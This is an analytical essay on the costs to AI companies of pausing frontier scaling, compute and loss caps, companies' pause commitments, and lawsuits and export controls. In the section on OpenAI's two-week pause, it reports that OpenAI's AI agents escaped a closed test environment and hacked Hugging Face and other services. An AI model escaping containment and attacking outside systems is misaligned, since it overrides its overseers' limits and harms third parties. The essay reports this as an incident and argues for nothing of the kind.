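Suppose an AI company takes in 100 a year. It spends 50 on serving customers and 60 on research and training, so it loses 10. Investors still value it at 1,000 because they expect it to grow. They want a 10 percent return, so a steady profit of 40 a year with no growth would be worth 400 to them.

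If the company freezes its models, it cuts research to 10 a year for upkeep. The result depends on what its competitors do and on whether it can sell its spare computing power.

| | Revenue | Serving customers | Research and upkeep | Yearly profit | Value of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps scaling | 100 | 50 | 60 | −10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
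| Everyone stops and sells the spare computing power | 200 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| The company stops alone | 50, then 25 | 25, then 12.5 | 10 | 15, then 2.5 | about 16 |

In the bottom row, the company loses half its revenue in the first year and half of the rest in the second, then closes. Discounted at 10 percent, its remaining profits are worth 15/1.1 + 2.5/1.21, or about 16. A company that stops alone therefore loses nearly all its value.

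If the companies all stopped together, a loss of 10 would become a profit of 40, but the owners would lose 600. A manager looking only at this year's accounts would support the freeze, but a shareholder who bought in at 1,000 would be angry.

If customers want twice as much of the same models at the same price, as assumed in the third row, a common freeze costs only a tenth of the value of the business. The collective cost thus ranges from 100 to 600 depending on a single guess about demand, so it is very hard to say in general whether AI companies could withstand a freeze.

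Debt makes a freeze worse for the owners. Suppose the company has borrowed 500. If everyone keeps scaling, the business is worth 1,000 and the owners' share is 500. If everyone stops and demand doesn't grow, the business loses 60 percent of its value and is worth 400, all of which goes to the lenders. The owners get nothing, so they would refuse a freeze under almost any pressure. If the company can sell its spare computing power, the owners keep 400 and lose only a fifth of their share.

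### The growth investors have already paid for

Real investors are more like the shareholder who paid 1,000. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by early December its shares had risen 45 percent. At the 10 percent return used in the example, a company that isn't growing has to earn $150 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, which was about $67 billion. Even if a freeze turned all of that revenue into profit, the profit would not support the valuation.

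A lower required return would narrow the gap, and sales of existing models could still grow a lot. But most of the company's value depends on business it doesn't have yet, and much of that business depends on models it hasn't trained.

Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A freeze would not cancel those commitments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If paying work for its existing models could fill all the new data centers, the commitments would be no problem, but otherwise they would act much like the debt in the example.

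Other companies have borrowed on the same expectation. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies, which own many of the data centers, were on track to issue more than $300 billion in bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

A freeze would hurt many firms that don't train frontier models. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue broke on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell by 12 percent. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 8 percent, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing. These suppliers would get none of the savings from a freeze, which would come largely from developers no longer buying their products. Even if a developer could accept a freeze that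 applied to every developer, its suppliers and lenders might lobby against the freeze.

Anthropic's managers have more freedom than most to accept such a loss. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A special share also gives its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Ordinary shareholders could sell their shares in protest but could not outvote the founders. The people making the decision would therefore risk less personally by conceding, though the company would lose just as much.

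### Who would catch up

The worked example assumes steady prices during a common freeze, but prices might fall because a freeze on the *level* of capability lets slower companies catch up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity skills. If others could keep improving until they reached the limit, free or very cheap models might match the leaders within a year.

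A small fall in prices would greatly reduce the invented company's value. If competition forces it to cut its prices by a fifth and it sells no more than before, revenue drops to 80 while costs stay at 60. Profit falls from 40 to 20, and the business is worth 200 instead of 400.

The leading company would much prefer a rule that slows everyone equally and preserves its lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing down. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal can still be sincere, but the same freeze can cost one company little and ruin another. OpenAI, which loses more money and has less momentum, might gain the most from lower research spending, or a freeze might leave it permanently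 in second place.

A common rule would at least need to bind only a few companies. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts the billions of sources of greenhouse gases with the handful of frontier AI developers. Judging by the open-weight models, the number of frontier developers will probably grow unless the rule also covers the companies close behind them.

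### A compute cap is not a capability cap

Some proposals would limit the computing power, or *compute*, that a company may use to train one model. Regulators like these limits because they can count chips, whereas nobody has a fully satisfactory measure of capability. But the limits restrict only one of the three ingredients of scaling.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a cap at that level would still have allowed it to sell those models.

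The cap might still have restricted the largest models. In an online discussion of these figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest line, Fable, used more.

Algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap over time. If companies need *a* times less compute each year to reach the same capability, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows a model that would have needed *C* × *a*^*t* when the cap was set. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 3 for *a*. Ho and colleagues later put it at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). After two years, a company under a cap of 10^26 operations could train a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10^26 operations on the lower estimate, or 36 × 10^26 on the higher.

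A cap on training compute would still slow companies down. Suppose that without it, the compute in the largest training runs would grow fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold. Together, these would multiply a model's effective compute by 12 each year. Under the cap, only the threefold gain remains, so the same progress would take about 2.3 years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a year's progress would take about 1.8 years under the cap. A company that needs something new to sell would give up far less under a cap than under a halt.

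Some of the remaining progress would come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest commercial models used millions of times more compute, so the proportions may not hold for them, but a cap on compute would not block either kind of gain.

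Researchers need compute to test their ideas for better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would therefore also slow algorithmic progress, while a limit on each training run would have little effect on it.

### Measuring what to cap

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on what a model can do instead of how much compute it used. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they had got better at understanding and monitoring their models. His main measure was *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word or symbol that actually comes next, its loss over *N* of them is

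*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

*Perplexity* is e^*L*. A model that assigns every correct answer a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity.

A limit on loss would cover better algorithms and better data as well as more compute. It would also hold companies back more now than it would have a few years ago. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. By this measure, a company that stopped lowering its loss for a year would give up as much progress as it used to make in seven years.

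But a limit on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A company subject to the limit could keep selling better models by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

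Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass any minimum. An auditor would spot that trick at once but would probably miss some subtler ones. They still support the proposal as a start.

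Each of these gaps lowers the cost to companies and reduces what campaigners gain. A rule that closed all of them would amount to a halt.

Larsen and colleagues worry most about progress that companies make but don't use. Under a limit on loss, researchers can keep finding better methods, and a company can apply them all at once if the limit ends. A temporary limit therefore costs a company much less than it appears to, because the company loses only part of the income and receives the rest later. The unused progress also gives every company a stronger reason to break the rule each month, because the model it could build by cheating keeps getting better.

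## How have AI companies answered calls to slow down or stop?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

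In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed the moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The signers asked for less than a permanent halt, and they asked every company at once so that none would lose customers to a competitor. But they could not make the companies stop together, and the first company to stop might have been the only one.

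The institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, the best-known protest group, wants a pause on the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Its demonstrations are often tiny. Holly Elmore, who runs the US branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

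In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. They addressed the companies, whereas climate hunger strikers had mostly addressed governments. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought it was too easy to ignore.

Trazzi then organized a march called Stop the AI Race, which gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause AI development if everyone else did too.

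That promise would cost a company nothing unless its competitors also agreed to stop, so the company would avoid the huge cost of stopping alone. If they did agree, stopping could still be expensive.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. No company is known to have changed its training plans because of the protests or the attack.

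### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known conditional pause commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it scaled its models faster than it could follow its safety procedures.

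The commitment did not depend on what competitors did, and at first it was fairly easy to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, which include software that blocks dangerous requests, at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

Anthropic could also change the requirements. In the month it introduced ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. This may be right, but the change shows that a promise is weak when the company that made it can rewrite its terms.

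On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause regardless of competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
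- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety.
- The company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. RAND, a research institute, has said that the strongest of its security standards for AI models is "currently not possible".

The policy also argues more broadly that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

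Anthropic replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review. It still promises to delay in some cases, but these promises depend on its competitors. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

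| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are as good |
| A competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
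| A competitor with weak safety measures is close behind | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

In the top row, Anthropic has promised to delay only while no competitor is close enough to take its customers. In the second row, a delay could be costly, but the company can avoid delaying by spending enough on safety. Campaigners worry most about the case in the bottom row.

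The change fits the cost model. In the last section's example, a promise to pause had an expected cost of 18 because the company saw a 2 percent chance of having to keep it. If the company later puts that chance at 30 percent, the expected cost rises to 270. Anthropic says in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while others race ahead, has not yet arisen but "looks likely enough" to prepare for.

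Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were now worthless. Others asked why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change, and that it could instead have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. Announcing the change was more honest than doing that. But a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do matters only if they keep going, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it began to look likely that they would.

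The decision was still hurting Anthropic's reputation in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the February change. The signers included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and some people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

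Investors don't seem to have minded much, judging by the rise in Anthropic's shares after it went public that month.

### What if a competitor doesn't stop?

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

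In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said more generally that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous system. But under all these policies, one careless developer can weaken the others' commitments. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a reckless competitor, Google DeepMind has more reason to lower its own.

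### What companies have granted

Companies have granted a fair number of requests without a law requiring it, but few of these concessions touched scaling.

| Concession | Company and date | Effect on scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and public safety goals | Anthropic, February 2026 | None |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies, September 2026 | None so far |
| Restricted access to cryptography findings | Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | None |
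| Later release of a new model, Astra | OpenAI, August 2026 | Indirect |
| Two-week pause in part of its training | OpenAI, August 2026 | Direct but brief |
| Largest planned training run put on hold | OpenAI, August 2026 | Direct, with no end date given |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

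Agreeing to audits is a procedural concession, although an auditor might find a problem serious enough to stop a training run. OpenAI had resisted making audits a legal duty. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily usually has more control over what the auditor examines and what happens afterwards.

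The newest concession concerns cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

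They argued that testing gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. They also plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027. They did not offer to slow down the models that had made the discoveries.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI came closest to granting the campaigners' main demand. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. On August 7 OpenAI determined that a separate unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at that level while a model is in development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

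OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products also continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

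The pause cost OpenAI money, and so did the new monitoring, which needs about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it checks. PitchBook's estimate of how fast a lead fades implies that a company would lose only 3 to 5 percent of its lead over competitors if it stopped all its research for two weeks, and OpenAI stopped just part of its research.

Astra was on sale by September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the release. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI announced that a more powerful model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

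Protesters probably had little to do with the pause. OpenAI had just had an alarming accident, and its own framework required it to act. It also had to consider its staff. Several of its leading safety specialists had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs a safety nonprofit, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if it had not paused. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so losing them can hurt a company far more than a demonstration outside its office.

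The episode is also some evidence that written commitments work. OpenAI still required safeguards during development, and it slowed down. Anthropic had dropped its firmest promise six months earlier, and that same week it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But the two companies were dealing with different models and accidents. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, so the commitment may not last.

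### The case for continuing

Developers argue that a halt would sacrifice enormous benefits. Anthropic says AI could speed up scientific discovery and transform health care and education. If a new drug arrives a year late, some people who needed it will die. Cigarette companies could never make a comparable argument for their product.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a one-year pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, more than AI could save in that year even if it prevented every death. A pause that didn't reduce the risk would only delay the benefits.

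Many developers think a pause by one company would do nothing, because its competitors would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the same argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Open-weight models are not far behind the leading models, so this problem would remain even if every American company stopped.

AI developers have responded by asking governments to help them all slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI then proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

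In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

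Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. This is a prisoners' dilemma only if the companies would rather all stop than all continue. In the last section's invented example, companies that cared only about money would rather all continue, because each was worth 1,000 if everyone kept scaling and between 400 and 900 if everyone stopped.

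Fear of catastrophe can change that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. With a 10 percent chance of losing everything, the company that keeps scaling is worth 900 on average, the same as under the most favorable freeze. So companies' support for a common slowdown could be sincere if their leaders take the danger as seriously as Hubinger does. An owner who thinks the danger is negligible would prefer to keep scaling even if every competitor offered to stop.

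Developers also say they need advanced models to study the dangers these models pose. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the strongest systems, so research on weaker ones could miss them. A company that falls behind also has less influence over how others build AI.

But although safety researchers need access to a strong model, they don't necessarily need a stronger one every few months. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments during its pause to test its safeguards, and prioritized safety research when it restarted paused work. The companies already have models that they can't fully explain or control, so their researchers would have enough problems to study during a pause of a year or two. After a much longer pause, they might know little about the kinds of AI that would come next.

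### Would a mass movement help?

Safety advocates used to work mostly through research, jobs at AI companies and private talks with officials. Some now want to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues against this in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*.

Leicht's main objection is that a movement needs a fixed demand, while good AI policy has to keep changing. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or at a particular amount of computing power, would already be out of date. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. There is no similar way to tell whether the risk from AI has fallen, so supporters may see any change in the demand as a betrayal.

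He also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. People who join because of lost jobs, data centers or dislike of technology companies may support laws that do little about catastrophic risk. He thinks a movement funded by safety organizations would make real public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, partly because they believed the opposition to it came from ordinary voters.

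Leicht worries that the public will blame moderate experts for what radical protesters do. He prefers small groups with narrow aims, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people campaigning against AI-generated images of child abuse.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway and will listen to whoever has organized. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction risk, accepts that most people care more about their children or a nearby data center than about extinction. He told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In one poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI, so a movement that talked only about extinction would probably stay small.

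Supporters also dispute that radicals always harm moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but her group's research found that it drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Rogers accepts that violence can damage a whole movement.

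Leicht is right that technical thresholds quickly become outdated, but a demand to stop doesn't need one. The 2025 superintelligence statement will mean much the same in five years. His worry about guilt by association is harder to answer. Philip Morris planned to portray some tobacco-control groups as extremists, and AI companies could use the attack on Altman's home to do the same to their critics.

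McCoy seems to have the better argument about power, at least if campaigners want a halt. Experts working privately can sometimes persuade a company to publish its test results or admit an auditor, because the company gives up little by doing so, but they have no obvious way to make it give up most of its value. However, a large movement against data centers or job losses might win laws on those subjects without limiting scaling.

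### Refusal or weak pressure?

AI companies have refused to stop, but campaigners have put little pressure on them. If all 50,000 people who, by the newsletter's count, signed the superintelligence statement canceled a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI would lose $12 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of its revenue. A million cancellations would cost it about half a percent. No company would give up its future models to avoid losses that small, so these refusals are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a serious threat.

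OpenAI's pause suggests that companies can make concessions on scaling under enough pressure. In this case, the pressure came from an accident and from inside the company, and the concession was small and temporary. It would be a stronger test if hundreds of researchers refused to train the next model. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act but did not threaten to refuse such work.

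Protesters in March 2026 demanded that AI companies promise to pause if all their competitors did. A company that feared only its competitors could do so safely. Anthropic and OpenAI have supported common limits, but neither has made that promise. Amodei has called stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a plan for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold, so the plan could slow the company a great deal or hardly at all.

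## Could laws and lawsuits do to AI companies what they did to tobacco?

Governments can restrict an AI company's products without its agreement. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Open letters and protests over the previous three years had not led to any comparable restriction.

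### Two models switched off

Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It said applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it still obeyed.

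The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers began to regain access the next day. Anthropic's concessions in return were procedural. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company promised to look for security problems and fix them, work on standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use.

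The episode shows that a government can take an AI model off the market within hours. Anthropic's customers reach its models over the internet, so the company can cut them off at once, whereas cigarettes sit in thousands of shops.

The order didn't tell Anthropic to stop training new models. The closest it came was barring foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the next models, from using Mythos 5. The department let them use it again two weeks later, but a long ban could have slowed the company's research considerably.

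Otherwise, controls on release don't restrict most of the work of scaling. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that developers use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. A company that can't sell its newest model can still use it to help build the next one, at least until lost income makes training unaffordable.

The threat of another order may matter more than the three lost weeks. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of the government turning off its models at will could hinder the sale. Investors had evidently stopped worrying about this by the time the company went public in November.

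### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on two export laws. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a license when goods might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there was no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person worldwide.

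It's also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has usually taken this to mean handing over something like source code. A person who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's code or *weights*, the numbers it learned in training.

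The department's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can, with effort, work backwards from the program to its source code.

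A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### A license in all but name

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The executive order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

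OpenAI soon treated government approval as necessary in practice. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a wider launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The center argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

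The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but has not published them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the rules cover. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Developers also lack some information because the government's assessments are classified. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, says companies have little ability to challenge a decision that the rules cover their model.

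A 30-day wait doesn't set a company back much. At the rate PitchBook estimates, a company that waited a month while its competitors carried on would lose 6 to 11 percent of its lead. If every leading developer had to wait, only developers outside the system would gain on them. But a secret system with no fixed standard could block a model for much longer, or block one company's model and approve a competitor's.

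The government probably couldn't turn this into formal licensing without Congress. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system unless an existing or new law authorized it.

### Suing over harm to users

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over similar harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

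These are the AI cases most like the tobacco suits, because states are suing a company for allegedly deceiving the public about a product that has hurt people. Proving that the product caused the harm will be harder, though. Researchers could compare lung cancer rates in smokers and nonsmokers, but a suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI can argue that the person would have died anyway.

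Even a complete victory might not slow capability scaling. OpenAI could pay damages, check users' ages and train ChatGPT to respond better in a crisis while building more powerful models. It might argue that a more capable model would be safer for vulnerable users.

### Suing to stop new models

On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This demand targets the companies' core product. Unlike the Dutch order against Shell, which bound only one company, it covers five competitors, so no defendant would lose customers to the other four.

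The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the plaintiffs name five such practices, including developing superintelligence and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the complaint, they quote the companies' executives on the dangers.

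No statute plainly forbids a company to build superintelligence. The plaintiffs will therefore have to connect it to some more general law or persuade the court that it is unfair. They face other obstacles too:

- Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it spent resources responding to a threat to its mission, apart from the costs of the lawsuit.
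- California judges can decline such cases if they would have to make complicated economic policy. A freeze on frontier AI fits that description rather well.
- The court would have to say which models are too advanced. The Dutch appeals court ran into a similar problem when it couldn't settle on a number for Shell.

The US Supreme Court's decision in Boulder's climate case could also limit what state courts may do about harm that crosses state borders. But four of the five companies are based in California, so a California court has a better claim to regulate them than a Colorado court has to regulate ExxonMobil.

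The nonprofits were probably right to ask for an order instead of money, because damages are poor at preventing catastrophes. Suppose a new model would earn a company *G* but has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. If the company is worth *V*, it can't pay more than *V* in damages, so an owner who cares only about money will release the model whenever

*G* > *p* × min(*H*, *V*).

Suppose a company would earn $20 billion from a project with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, five times what the company would earn. But if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, it can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected bill is only $15 billion and it does better by going ahead. If the harm were human extinction, the company would pay no damages, because no one would be left to sue.

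A court order can prevent harm that no company could pay for. But a judge has to be convinced of the danger before the harm happens, and in the 1990s even juries who could see the harm from smoking usually sided with the tobacco companies.

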